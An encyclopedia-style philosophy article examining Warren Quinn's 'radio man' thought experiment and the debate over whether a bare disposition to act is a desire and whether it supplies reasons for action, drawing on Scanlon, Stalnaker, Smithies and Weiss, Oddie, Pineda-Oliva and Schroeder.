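# Quinn's radio man: whether a bare drive is a desire or only a disposition

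## What a desire is supposed to do

The radio man is a thought experiment by the American philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagined being in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off, although he does not want to hear anything and sees no point in turning it on. In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Quinn argued that this state gives him no reason to turn on radios. Several later writers have argued that it is not even a desire to turn them on. A state like this, which moves an agent toward a result without any thought or feeling in its favour, is a bare drive. Someone could agree with Quinn but reject the later claim, holding that the man does want the radios on but that this kind of wanting gives him no reason to turn them on.

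The case is puzzling because philosophers commonly hold that desires both move us to act and give us reasons to act, and a bare drive seems to do only the first. T. M. Scanlon, a moral philosopher who discussed Quinn's example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), described the common view in a passage that Copp and Sobel (2002) quote in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*. On that view, desires are "motivationally efficacious", meaning that they are usually, perhaps always, what moves us to act. They are also "normatively significant", meaning that what a person has reason to do depends, generally or always, on what would fulfil her desires. Scanlon rejected the view, though he had once accepted a good part of it. Copp and Sobel point out that a great deal of moral theory and rational choice theory still relies on the claim that reasons depend on desires.

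### Reasons that explain and reasons that favour

Suppose Anna wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge, and opens the fridge door. Her desire and belief together explain why she opened it. Anything that explains why an agent acted is an explanatory reason, whether or not it counts in favour of the action. A normative reason is a consideration that does count in favour of an action. If there is beer in the fridge and Anna would enjoy it, those facts count in favour of opening the door.

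The two kinds of reason usually coincide, which makes them easy to confuse, but they differ when something goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the case of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but no fact about Desdemona favours it. She has been faithful, and it is hard to see how infidelity could have favoured murder anyway. The entry also distinguishes a motivating reason, which is the consideration in the light of which the agent acts. Since Othello is thinking about Desdemona rather than his own mind, his motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, not his belief in it.

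Suppose Anna goes to the fridge for a beer, but her brother has drunk the last bottle. An adviser who knew all the facts would have told her to stay in her chair, yet getting up was sensible given what she had to go on. Philosophers mark the difference by distinguishing objective reasons, which depend on the facts, from subjective reasons, which depend on the agent's own view of them. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, say explicitly that their question about the radio man concerns subjective reasons. Quinn's own word was "rationalize", which here means to make an action sensible from the agent's point of view, and not only to cause it. (It does not mean making up excuses afterwards.) Anna's desire for beer rationalizes her trip to the fridge, even though she was mistaken about what was in it. The radio man need not be mistaken about anything. He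 may know exactly which radios are off and how to turn them on, and the doubt is whether his state makes it sensible for him to do so.

A normative reason can also be weak. Anna may have some reason to drink a beer and a much better reason not to, because she has to drive later. The better reason outweighs the other, but she still has both. So the claim that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios is much stronger than the claim that he ought to do something else. It means that his state doesn't give him even a weak reason to turn on a radio, even when one is within reach and he would lose nothing by turning it on.

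### Where a chain of wanting stops

Anna also wants to open the fridge, but only because that is the way to the beer. If she learned that the beer was in the garage, she would lose interest in the fridge. Her desire to open it is instrumental, because she wants to open it only as a means to something else. The beer may also be a means, perhaps to quenching her thirst. Sooner or later the chain stops at something she wants, but not for the sake of anything further, such as the taste.

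A basic desire is a desire for something not wanted as a means to anything else or for any further reason. So a desire can be non-instrumental without being basic. A man may want to learn Greek because he has become convinced that it is worth knowing in itself. He does not want it as a means, but Smithies and Weiss would not count his desire as basic, because it depends on a belief about the value of Greek. A person can also want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise.

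The distinction matters here because whatever power instrumental desires have to give reasons seems to come from the desires they serve. If Anna has a reason to get the beer, she has a reason to open the fridge, and her wanting to open it does not add a second one. Any account on which reasons come from desires must therefore trace them back to basic desires. Quinn accordingly gave the radio man no further purpose for turning on radios. If the man did it to hear the news, his behaviour would be easy to understand, and we would be interested in his desire for news instead.

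### The motivational theory

If Anna desires a beer, she will typically go and get one. She will also find the thought of it pleasant, notice her mind coming back to it, and judge that a beer would be a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these tendencies make up the desire and which only tend to accompany it. Some philosophers don't single any out, and count a state as a desire if it has enough of the usual features. Most do, and the most common choice is the tendency to act.

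Philosophers call any state of mind that favours something, such as wanting, hoping or valuing, a pro-attitude. Donald Davidson, whose paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) shaped the modern discussion, held that we act for a reason when a pro-attitude and a suitable belief together cause what we do. Philosophers disagree about whether all pro-attitudes are at bottom one kind of state. Writers on ethics often use "desire" for the whole class, and Copp and Sobel warn that this can make a disagreement look sharper than it is. A philosopher who denies that the radio man has a desire in the everyday sense need not disagree with one who says he has a desire in the broad sense.

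A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. It shows itself only when something triggers it and nothing interferes. A fragile glass, for example, is disposed to break when struck, but it can go a century without breaking if nobody strikes it, and packing it in straw may protect it even if someone does.

A functional state is defined by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of or how it feels. Similarly, anything that responds to smoke with a warning is a smoke alarm, whatever is inside the case. According to Pettit's *Desire* (1998), to treat desire as a functional state is to characterize it by the job it does with belief in producing action, not by any particular feeling.

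According to the motivational theory of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about, given one's beliefs. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in *Intention* (1957) that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". But people also want things they are making no effort to get, because the shop is far away or the evening is cold. So it seems better to identify desire with a disposition to act, which a person can have without acting on it, than with trying. On the simplest version of the theory, to desire P is to be disposed to act so as to bring P about. This counts too much as desire. A woman with a stutter is disposed to do something that results in her stuttering, but she does not thereby want to stutter. The phrase "given one's beliefs" is meant to exclude such cases.

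The usual remedy is to bring in belief. The woman with the stutter is not disposed to do whatever she thinks will make her stutter. Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition has become the standard statement of the improved theory. On his account, a person desires that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P true if her beliefs were true.

The supposition at the end of the definition, that the agent's beliefs are true, lets us identify what Anna wants even though the fridge is empty. Judged by results, she has shown only a tendency to open fridges with no beer in them. In a world that matched her beliefs, the same movements would have got her a beer, and that makes beer the object of her desire. The definition also allows behaviour to change while a desire stays the same. If Anna learns that the beer is in the garage, she will walk in the opposite direction, still wanting beer.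 Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, suggests two repairs to Stalnaker's wording. First, only the beliefs that bear on how to get the thing have to be true, so Anna's errors about medieval history do not matter. Second, perceptions or memories can take the place of beliefs, which allows for the possibility that dogs have desires too.

Nearly everyone agrees that desires normally help to cause action. The motivational theory makes the stronger claim that having the right sort of disposition is both necessary and sufficient for having a desire. Two rival families of theory require more. On the evaluative theory, the thing must seem good to the person, or worth pursuing, and on the affective theory, she must feel drawn to it or be disposed to feel that way.

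The motivational theory is bold, but it is easy to see why it became the default view. If wanting a beer is just being disposed to get one, there is no puzzle about why people who want beer go and get it. The theory also fits the way we ordinarily explain what people do by what they want and believe. Pineda-Oliva adds that a defender can use general facts about dispositions to explain desires that produce no action. Anna still wants to pass her exam when she is asleep, just as a glass in the cupboard is still fragile. She still wants the beer when she leaves it alone because she has to drive, but a stronger desire interferes. She can even want the weather to turn cooler, provided that she would try to cool it if she came to believe she could. The theory explains some desires less easily, such as a person's wish never to have been born, which no action could bring about. Supporters can reply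 that this is a wish and not strictly a desire, or that the person is disposed to act but that sensible people seldom give way to such a disposition.

### What the case divides

Two doctrines named after David Hume figure in the dispute, and their shared name has caused much confusion. It is not settled that Hume held either. The Humean view of motivation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) defines it, is the psychological claim that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without a desire. The Humean view of reasons is that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire of hers, and that the desire is the source of the reason.

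A familiar argument leads from the first view to the second. A consideration can be a reason for Anna only if it can motivate her, and nothing can motivate her without a desire, so she has no reasons without desires. The first premise can be challenged, so a philosopher can accept the second and still reject the conclusion. Baker (2014), in *The Abductive Case for Humeanism over Quasi-Perceptual Theories of Desire*, notes that someone who holds that beliefs and motives are separate states can still treat facts about reasons as basic and independent of what anyone wants.

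The Humean view of reasons, as just stated, makes desire necessary for having a reason. Those who hold it usually also accept the converse, that a desire is sufficient, other things being equal, for having at least some reason to do what would fulfil it. Quinn's radio man is a possible counterexample to the converse. It could not show that there are reasons without desires, because the man is supposed to have no reason at all.

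The opposing view, the guise of the good, is that whatever an agent wants or intentionally does appears good to the agent in some way. Tenenbaum (2013) stresses in *Guise of the Good* that "good" here does not mean morally good; for Anna's beer, it is enough that it would taste nice. The idea was widely accepted in medieval philosophy, and Orsi, in *The modern guise of the good*, credits Anscombe's *Intention* with reviving interest in it in the twentieth century. The thesis is broader than the evaluative theory of desire because it also covers intentional action. It conflicts with the Humean separation of states that represent the world from states that move us, because it makes seeing the object as good part of the motive itself.

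These positions conflict over the radio man because three claims, each with some support, cannot all be true. The first is that the man has no reason to turn on radios. The second is that his state is a basic desire to turn them on, if his beliefs guide it as Stalnaker's definition requires. The third is that every basic desire gives the person who has it some reason to act. Quinn was sure of the first claim and undecided about the second. A defender of the motivational theory who agrees with him about the first has to give up the third. Smithies and Weiss keep the third and give up the second, so they have to find something in a desire that the radio man lacks.

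## Quinn's case and what his argument shows

Quinn could be sure that the radio man has no reason, yet unsure whether he has a desire, because he was writing about reasons. He invented the case to attack one view of what makes an action sensible, so he needed only the kind of state that view treats as a source of reasons. It did not matter to him whether "desire" was the right word for that state.

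### The case

Quinn imagines himself as the man, in a "strange functional state" that disposes him to turn on radios. When he sees that a nearby radio is off, he tries, "all other things being equal", to get it turned on. That qualification means he can walk past a radio because he is late for a train and still be in the state, just as Anna still wants her beer when she has to drive.

Quinn then rules out every purpose that might make sense of this. The man does not want music or news, has no unusual appetite for entertainment or information, and is not trying to hear anything. His disposition is "basic rather than instrumental". Quinn adds that the state involves nothing more, which seems to exclude any satisfaction when the radio comes on and any discomfort while it stays off.

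Quinn's wording is ambiguous. Someone who tries to get a radio turned on sounds like a person with a goal, who would look for the plug if the switch did nothing, but a state that starts up at the sight of a nearby radio sounds more like a reflex. Copp and Sobel complain that the example is under-described and distinguish two readings. On the thin reading, the man has only a triggered tendency. When he passes a radio, his arm shoots out and his wrist turns the knob, much as some people salivate when they pass a hot-dog stand. On the thick reading, he has a flexible pattern of planning, noticing and pursuing. He thinks about turning on radios, works out how to get at them, and objects when somebody stands in his way.

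Smithies and Weiss assume something close to the thick reading. Their radio man acts intentionally, guided by his beliefs and his other desires. He will go into a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes someone has wired them to explosives. Quinn's description allows this reading but does not require it.

### The view under attack

At the start of *Putting Rationality in Its Place*, Quinn asks whether moral thought rests on beliefs, which can be true or false, or on noncognitive attitudes, such as feelings, desires, preferences and decisions, which cannot. He sets aside a newer dispute over whether a moral claim could be true even if we could never find reasons to accept it. Both sides of that dispute agree that there are moral truths, and Quinn thinks the older question is more fundamental. Borrowing J. L. Mackie's terms, he calls those who build morality on noncognitive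 attitudes subjectivists and their opponents objectivists.

A subjectivist also needs an account of practical reason, and the natural one is that reason serves a person's basic pro-attitudes. Anna can use reason to work out that the beer is in the garage, or that she cannot both drink and drive home, but not that she is mistaken to want the taste of beer, because a basic pro-attitude is neither true nor false.

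The philosopher Colin McGinn, reviewing a book of essays in honour of Philippa Foot in the London Review of Books (*Good Things*), read Quinn's paper as an attack on Foot. She had argued that moral judgments give a person reasons only in conjunction with her interests and desires. McGinn compares them, on this view, to the rule in England against holding one's fork in the right hand, which gives a reason only to people who want to follow it. So a man who agrees that keeping promises is good, but has no desire that keeping his promise would serve, is not irrational if he breaks it. Critics of Foot's view usually focus on that man, but Quinn's argument casts doubt on whether even a person who wants to keep her promises gets a reason from wanting to.

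Foot edited Quinn's collected papers, *Morality and Action*. Her *Introduction* (1994) records that he died in September 1991, when the last two papers were at the printers. He therefore never had the chance to answer the writers who took up his example.

Radios suit Quinn's purpose because most people's first reaction to the case is that there is no point in having every radio on, and a subjectivist cannot say this if it means that the man is pursuing the wrong thing. If basic pro-attitudes cannot be mistaken, one toward radios is as much in order as one toward health or friendship.

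### The argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. On the subjectivist's view, a basic pro-attitude is a state that disposes a person to act in a certain way.
2. The radio man's state is a state of that kind.
3. His state does not give him even a prima facie reason to turn on radios.
4. Nothing in the view separates his state from other basic pro-attitudes.
5. So basic pro-attitudes, if they are what the view takes them to be, do not rationalize anything.

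A prima facie reason is one that other considerations may outweigh, so under premise 3 the man's state doesn't give him even a weak reason to turn on radios. Quinn includes radios "available for cost-free on-turning", where nothing counts against turning them on. He grants that the state may help to causally explain why the man turns on a particular radio, but says it "does not make the act sensible". The claim is about what reason the state gives him "in itself". If somebody paid him a pound for each radio, he would have a reason to turn them on, but so would anyone else who could use the money.

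Quinn gives no argument for premise 3, as Smithies and Weiss observe. He expects the reader to look at the case and agree. Pineda-Oliva disagrees and thinks the man's disposition rationalizes what he does, just as any desire would.

Premise 4 extends the verdict on the radio man to everyone. If Anna's wanting the taste of beer is only a state that disposes her to get it, she differs from the radio man only in what she is disposed to pursue, and the subjectivist has said that no object of pursuit is more correct than another. So if his state gives him no reason, hers doesn't give her one either. But it seems obvious that Anna has some reason to get a beer, so there must be more to her situation than the view allows. The conclusion also applies to instrumental desires, since Anna's wish to open the fridge can only pass on a reason she already has for getting the beer.

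Without premise 4, Quinn's case would be only a minor problem for the Humean view of reasons. The philosophy blog The Space of Reasons (2014) discusses Ulrike Heuer's attack on that view, which borrows Quinn's example. Someone who holds only that all reasons come from desires can admit that a few strange desires give no reasons, just as someone who thinks that all wine comes from grapes can admit that some grapes never become wine. The general conclusion that no basic desire gives a reason is much worse for her, because combined with her view it implies that nobody has a reason to do anything.

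Quinn's conclusion also applies only to a pro-attitude "whose salient function is to dispose an agent to act", which he says is not the kind of thing that can rationalize. He does not say that wanting a beer never helps to make it sensible to get one. A reader who thinks that wanting involves more than being disposed to act can accept every step of his argument.

Quinn's argument falls short of his larger target. His list of noncognitive attitudes includes feelings and emotions, and it is not obvious that a feeling is just a state that disposes a person to act. Grief is noncognitive, since it is neither true nor false, but a grieving man may not be disposed to do anything in particular. A subjectivist who rests practical reason on feelings can therefore reject premise 1, and the radio man example does not refute her, because he has no feelings about radios.

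### What Quinn adds, and two repairs

According to Quinn, the man's action makes sense from his point of view only if he thinks that the direction in which his state points him "leads to something good (either in act or result)", or takes him away from something bad. He might think that turning knobs is fun, which would be a good in the act, or that his neighbour will enjoy the music, which would be a good in the result. The action can make sense to him even if the thought is false, for example because the neighbour is deaf. But the thought is still the sort of thing that can be true or false, and the subjectivist was trying to explain practical reason without any such thoughts about what is good.

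Copp and Sobel raise a difficulty for a similar proposal by Scanlon, and it applies to Quinn as well. Many philosophers hold that beliefs and thoughts are themselves functional states. If the trouble with the radio man's state is that it is merely functional, adding a second functional state will not help. Quinn's best answer is that he does not object to functional states as such. The man's disposition moves him toward radios, while the added thought would present turning them on as worth doing, whatever kind of state a thought is. This answer depends entirely on the thought's content. Phrases like "mere functional state", which Quinn himself uses, then look a little misleading, because they suggest that the defect is being functional.

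A defender of desire-based reasons might try to repair the view instead. According to McGinn's review, Quinn argues that reasons have to justify actions and that only propositions can justify anything. A desire is not a proposition, so the defender must say that the reason is a proposition about the desire, either that I have it or that satisfying it would be good.

McGinn thinks the radio case refutes the proposal that the reason is simply that I have the desire. He adds the example of someone with vertigo who feels a desire to jump off a high building. He argues that a reason ought to bring out some good in the action, and that the mere fact that I have a desire does not. But the proposal's defender denies exactly this, so McGinn needs further argument to use it against her. The vertigo case does not help much, because the reasons against jumping are so strong that a slight reason in favour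 would be very hard to notice. Quinn's own example is better because there is no reason against turning on the radio, but it brings us back to premise 3 and to whether we share Quinn's verdict.

The other repair does give the man a reason if satisfying his desire would be good. But it gives up the view it was meant to save, since the reason now comes from something's being good, and satisfying desires is only one good among many. McGinn points out that this would be so even if there were some good in satisfying every desire. And if a person's own satisfaction can be a reason because it is good, it is hard to see why other people's welfare could not also be a reason for her, whether or not she wants it.

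### Quinn's silence about desire

Near the end of the paper, Quinn says he has been careful not to ask whether his odd state is a basic desire to turn on radios, because "I am not at all sure of the answer". He does feel sure that the state "cannot ground reasons for action", whether or not it is enough for a desire.

Commentators have often described Quinn's case in ways that answer the question for him. McGinn describes the example as one of "a brute desire" to turn on radios. Pineda-Oliva, who discusses the case to reject it, says Quinn concluded that the disposition is not a desire. Quinn made neither claim. Smithies and Weiss report him correctly, and they deliberately describe the case without the word "desire" to avoid prejudging the answer.

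The numbered argument does not show that the man has no desire. Even if it proves Quinn's conclusion, the man may have a kind of desire that gives no reasons. To rule this out, we need a further premise, which Smithies and Weiss accept, that every basic desire gives some reason to act.

One can also argue directly for "no desire" by adding details about the man that make it hard to believe he wants the radios on. Several later versions of the story add such details, which sometimes cause problems.

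### The case retold

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon describes a man who "feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees". His version mostly follows Quinn's, and adds that the man is not trying to avoid silence. But Quinn did not say that his man feels anything, and a felt urge is often unpleasant to resist. If the radio man is uncomfortable until he turns the knob, then turning it brings relief, which is a good result by Quinn's own standard. Scanlon's man may therefore have a reason that Quinn's man lacks. Scanlon also draws a further conclusion from the example. As Copp and Sobel report, he takes it to show that a mere functional state lacks something essential to the most common cases of desire, a tendency to see something good in the thing desired.

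The demon comes from the philosopher Graham Oddie's *Desire and the Good* (2017), which defends an evaluative theory of desire and uses a character called Radioman against Stalnaker's definition. A malevolent demon puts a chip in Radioman's brain, so that whenever he believes he can turn on a radio within reach, he turns it on. Oddie leaves out Quinn's clause about other things being equal and the word "try". Radioman "just finds himself turning the damn things on", in a passage quoted in *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) by the blogger who writes as Atheist Ethicist.

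The blogger replies that this is unfair to Stalnaker, because Stalnaker's definition is about being disposed to act, and a man whose muscles are controlled by a chip is not acting. The movement of his arm is more like a heartbeat. This seems right as far as it goes. Oddie's version is a clear case of no desire largely because it allows only the thin reading, and on that reading a defender of the motivational theory can agree that Radioman does not want the radios on. We learn little from it about a man who plans how to reach radios and changes his plans when he learns something new.

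The chip also gives the state a sinister origin, which may affect our judgment more than it should. Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 07* (2018) recounts how Oddie pairs Radioman with Radiowoman, who behaves in the same way. To her, though, a radio's being on seems good. She feels drawn to the prospect, and she is satisfied when the sound comes on. Oddie counts this as a desire, though a defective one, even if a demon's chip produced it. So the demon cannot be what stops Radioman from having a desire. The blogger adds that evolution gave us hunger and thirst without aiming at anything good, and nobody concludes that a hungry person has no desire for food. The contrast between the two characters is a rather imprecise test of theories, however. Radioman lacks the impression of goodness, the attraction and the satisfaction, so if Radiowoman has a desire and he does not, any one of the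 three might be responsible.

Oddie adds that Radioman does not like the sound of blaring radios and would be just as happy if radios did not exist. Other versions go further. In the blogger's summary he hopes that there is no radio nearby, and in Pineda-Oliva's version he may say that he detests turning radios on. Indifference and loathing are different, and Quinn mentioned neither. A man who loathes turning on radios has something against doing it, whereas Quinn wanted to know whether the state gave any reason to turn them on when there was no reason against it. The loathing also does not prove that he has no desire to turn them on. Pineda-Oliva compares him to a drug addict who says she detests taking drugs while she is taking them. He thinks that she wants the drug and also wants not to want it, and that Radioman may be in the same position.

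Pineda-Oliva offers a variant to show that the radio man bothers us only because he turns on radios for its own sake. Suppose the demon gives someone a disposition to be in noisy places. On entering a quiet room, he turns on a radio, opens the window to let in the traffic noise, or starts to sing. Pineda-Oliva says we could easily explain this by a desire for noise. He is probably right, but his variant makes two changes at once. Turning on the radio now serves a further purpose, and the man can switch between several ways of getting noise. The switching may be why his behaviour looks more like wanting. But Quinn could still ask about noise what he asked about radios. If the man sees nothing good in noise and gets nothing out of it, his singing is easier to explain than the original man's knob-turning, but not clearly more sensible.

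### Could the opposing view exclude him?

Most of these writers, on whichever side, treat the radio man as a special case. According to premise 4, the subjectivist has no right to do so. To reject this premise, she must name a condition that ordinary basic desires meet and the radio man's state does not. She must be able to accept the condition without bringing in thoughts about what is good. The condition must also bear on reasons, because merely refusing to call the man's state a "desire" would leave Quinn's question unanswered.

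If she said that turning on radios is too odd a thing to want for its own sake, she would also have to exclude whims, which Copp and Sobel point out are trivial basic desires that people have all the time. Worse, she would bring back the objectivist's idea that some things are more worth wanting than others. Copp and Sobel do think that the oddity explains much of our reaction to the case. We expect people to be able to connect a wish to turn on radios with something else they want, such as hearing music, but we don't expect this when someone wants to be healthy.

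Copp and Sobel suggest that the radio man's state lacks the complexity of an ordinary desire. Someone who wants coffee ice cream is disposed to seek it, plan how to get it, notice when a shop sells it, and think about it when there is none around. On the thin reading, the radio man has only one such tendency, so a subjectivist can fairly reply that his state was never a pro-attitude and that premise 2 fails. But we can also imagine a radio man who plans routes past shop windows, notices radios before he notices people, and carries spare batteries. Copp and Sobel would then say that he wants to turn on radios and does so intentionally, much as a small child wants to be cuddled without thinking that cuddling is good. They may be right, but Quinn's question was whether the state makes the action sensible. A reader who saw no reason to turn on radios in the single tendency may still see none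 when the others are added.

Another possible condition is that the man must want to be moved as he is. This would exclude the Radioman who loathes his habit, but not Quinn's original character, who has no stated view of it. Suppose he also wants to be the sort of person who turns on radios. On the subjectivist's account, this want is another state that disposes him to act, here to keep up his original disposition. It is hard to see how the want could give him a reason if the original disposition could not.

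Copp and Sobel mention a quite different reply, in which a Humean treats desire as basic and declines to explain it in other terms, as Scanlon does with the idea of a reason. She would then deny premise 1, since she no longer says that a basic desire is a state that disposes us to act, or defines it in any other way. Quinn's argument would not apply to her view, but she could no longer say what Anna has that the radio man lacks, except a desire.

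The most promising condition is liking. Smithies and Weiss discuss a proposal by Michael Smith, who notes that people usually like the results they are disposed to bring about. According to Smith, this liking is what the radio man lacks, since he is disposed to turn on radios but would not like having them on. The Space of Reasons makes a similar suggestion on behalf of the Humean. If the man takes no pleasure in the thought of the radios being on, the Humean can say that he has a pathological urge and not a desire, because Humeans never had to count every disposition to act as a desire. Anna meets the condition because she would like the beer, and people with whims usually meet it because they enjoy indulging them. Liking something is neither true nor false, so a subjectivist can appeal to it without becoming an objectivist.

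If this is right, premise 4 holds only for a subjectivist who accepts premise 1 as it stands, and she can avoid the conclusion by requiring liking as well as a disposition. Quinn could reply that enjoyment is one of the good results he had in mind, so Anna's reason comes from the goodness of the pleasure and not from her attitude. The subjectivist will say that pleasure gives us reasons because we like it, whether or not we also think it is good. The radio man's case cannot help us decide between these views, since he gets no pleasure from radios and does not think turning them on is good.

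## Does a bare drive give any reason to act?

A defender of desire-based reasons can reject Quinn's verdict and say that the radio man does have a reason to turn on radios. She then does not have to find something that he lacks. According to Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, Humeans have repeatedly answered such cases by saying that they do not share the intuition, as John Rawls did about a man whose plan in life is to count blades of grass. To persuade a Humean who responds this way, Quinn's side needs an argument that does not rely on that intuition.

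### What the man finds when he reflects

Smithies and Weiss imagine the radio man asking himself why he keeps turning on radios. He doesn't feel like listening to anything, he doesn't enjoy turning knobs, and nobody benefits. He can see that he keeps doing it, but that doesn't count in favor of doing it. They say the only reasonable conclusion for him to draw is that he has no reason to turn on radios.

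It does not follow straight away that he has none, because people can have objective reasons they know nothing about. But Smithies and Weiss are asking about subjective reasons, and for these they propose a principle they call the reflective access constraint. A person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for her to believe, on the basis of reflection, that she has one. The argument is then:

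1. A person has a subjective reason to do something only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has a reason to do it.
2. It would not be rational for the radio man to believe, on reflection, that he has a reason to turn on radios.
3. So he has no subjective reason to turn on radios.

Smithies and Weiss raise two objections to the obvious suggestion that the radio man could cite his disposition as a reason to turn on radios. First, he cannot discover the disposition by reflection, since he has to infer it from what he does, much as an onlooker would. Second, knowing about it would not help him, because merely being disposed to do something does not count in favour of doing it.

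Smithies and Weiss support the constraint with a parallel case about belief. Some people with damage to the visual parts of the brain have blindsight: they say that they see nothing in one region of their visual field, yet guess surprisingly well about what is there. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a super-blindsighter, who doesn't need to be prompted to guess. Unconscious vision gives him reliable beliefs about his blind field, so he finds himself believing that there is an X on the left, and there usually is. Smithies and Weiss think that he has no reason for this belief unless he also has evidence that he is reliable. The constraint explains why, since without that evidence he can find nothing on reflection that supports the belief. The radio man is meant to be the corresponding case for action.

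Philosophers who think that a reliable process is enough to justify a belief will reject the verdict on the super-blindsighter. Even if the verdict is right, the two cases differ in what self-knowledge adds. If the super-blindsighter learns of his excellent record, he gains a reason for his belief, because the record is evidence that the X is there. The radio man, on learning of his disposition, finds out only what he is likely to do next. This seems to help Quinn, since even complete self-knowledge would not give the man a reason to act. A Humean will say that the comparison is unfair, because beliefs need evidence in order to fit the facts, as they are supposed to, whereas a basic desire is not supposed to fit anything, so we should not expect evidence for it.

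Critics often complain that principles of this kind over-intellectualize by requiring people to be able to state their reasons. Smithies and Weiss reply that the constraint concerns what it would be rational to believe, and that a person may be unable to form a belief her evidence supports. For example, Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson have the same evidence that Moriarty committed the murder, but only Holmes can work it out. This is a good answer for Watson, who would understand the conclusion if Holmes told him, but it is less convincing for a hungry dog. Smithies and Weiss say that such an animal has a reason to look for food, so they must hold that it would be rational for the dog to believe a claim about reasons, even though no dog could understand that claim.

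The constraint also starts a regress. If Anna has a reason to open the fridge, she has a reason to believe that she has that reason. The constraint applies to reasons for belief too, so she also has a reason to believe that she has this second reason, and so on without end. Smithies and Weiss accept the regress but say it is harmless because it is one of reasons, not beliefs. Anyone with a reason to believe that it is raining also has a reason to believe that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or snowing or Tuesday, and so on, but she does not have to form all these beliefs.

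Smithies and Weiss's main positive argument is about akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment. It seems irrational to do something while doubting that it is rational to do it. Without the constraint, a person could have good reasons to act and also be rational in doubting that she had any, so acting despite her doubts could be perfectly rational. Smithies and Weiss respond to the objection that a clever teacher could make it rational to believe a false theory of rationality. They reply that anyone who believes such a theory is less than perfectly rational, as everybody is.

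But a Humean can accept the constraint and reject the argument's second premise. If wanting something always gives a reason to pursue it, the radio man could work this out by reflection and apply it to himself. Smithies and Weiss can hardly object to his relying on a general principle, since on their own view a person who feels attracted to something can tell by reflection that feelings of this kind give her a reason. Their remaining objection is that he has to observe his own behaviour to learn of his disposition. This is doubtful on the thick reading, which is close to the one they adopt, because a man who crosses a room to turn on a radio normally knows what he is doing without watching himself. The argument therefore depends on the claim that being disposed to do something gives no reason to do it, which the Humean denies.

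### Doing something for its own sake

Pineda-Oliva thinks that the radio man puzzles Quinn's readers only because he has no further purpose in turning on radios, and that they mistake this for his having no reason. We usually expect to hear about a further purpose when we ask why someone is doing something, but people also do things for their own sake. A man may follow a bird's flight with his eyes just to follow it, and not to learn how birds use their wings. His desire to do so explains what he does and rationalizes it. Pineda-Oliva thinks the radio man's disposition rationalizes turning on radios "in exactly the same sense".

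This diagnosis does not fit other cases. People hum, doodle and skim stones for no further purpose, and nobody finds this puzzling. Quinn made the disposition basic so that no further aim could supply a reason for acting on it. Pineda-Oliva reads him as saying that it fails to rationalize because it is basic, but Quinn allowed that the good in an action may lie in the action itself. If the man follows the bird because its flight is graceful, Quinn can agree that this makes sense.

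Pineda-Oliva concedes that the man watching the bird may see some good in it, while the radio man apparently sees none in turning on radios. He attributes this to the strange way the demon gave the radio man his desire. But Quinn's story has no demon. To make the two cases match, we have to suppose that the man watching the bird finds it neither beautiful nor interesting, gets no pleasure or rest from watching it, and just keeps turning his head to keep it in view. Described like this, he needs explaining as much as the radio man does.

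Pineda-Oliva also wonders whether the demon could install such a complex disposition without installing a vague thought that turning on radios is good. If he could not, a bare drive on the thick reading would be impossible. Quinn's case would then not count against the motivational theory, but the result would also support the theory's opponents, because it would mean that nobody can have a full pattern of wanting without seeing some good in its object.

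Part of the disagreement is about the word "rationalize". Pineda-Oliva claims that the radio man has a reason in "at the very least" the sense in which desires rationalize the actions they cause, which he says they do because we learn the agent's purpose from them. Suppose we see a man in a shop groping behind a shelf. When we learn that he is trying to get a radio turned on, we understand what he is doing. We can predict that he will look for the socket, and criticize him for pulling the wrong cable. We would learn less from being told that his arm had gone into spasm. Likewise, once we know that the imaginary noise-seeker is after noise, we can see why he opens the window and starts to sing.

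Quinn can accept all of this, since the man he described tries to get radios turned on and so has a purpose of some kind. Quinn was asking whether the man's state makes it sensible to pursue that purpose. The state does rationalize the action in Pineda-Oliva's minimal sense, because it provides an explanatory reason that involves a goal, but it can do this without giving the man a normative reason. The subjectivist whom Quinn attacked also needs more than the minimal sense. If we learned from Anna's desire for beer only what she was after, we still wouldn't know whether she had any reason to go to the fridge.

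### Reasons too weak to mention

A bolder Humean says that the man has a normative reason, and that we overlook it because it is so weak. This reply draws on Schroeder's *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* (2007), which starts from an example of two people invited to a party. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley cannot stand it, so when they learn that the guests will be dancing, Ronnie has a reason to go and Bradley has a reason to stay away. On Schroeder's theory, Ronnie's reason is just the fact about the dancing. His desire is a background condition, which has to hold for that fact to be a reason but is not part of the reason.

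This would help with the problem about reflection. Ronnie thinks about the dancing and not about his own psychology, and the radio man could likewise think about the radio. If he has a desire, the fact that the knob works the radio is a reason for him to turn the knob. His reason for turning on the radio is harder to identify. According to *A New Theory of Humean Reasons?*, a critical note on Schroeder's view, the theory provides no plausible reasons for actions that simply bring about what a person non-derivatively desires. For the radio man, turning on a radio is an action of this kind. Many facts explain how to turn on a radio, but it is hard to think of one that explains why turning on a radio would promote turning on a radio.

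Schroeder's argument about weak reasons answers the objection that Humeans recognize too many reasons. In his example, Aunt Margaret wants to recreate on Mars a picture from a home-decorating catalogue. Nobody will give her a spacecraft, so she would have to build one in her backyard. The Humean theory implies that she has a reason to start building, but most people would say that she has none.

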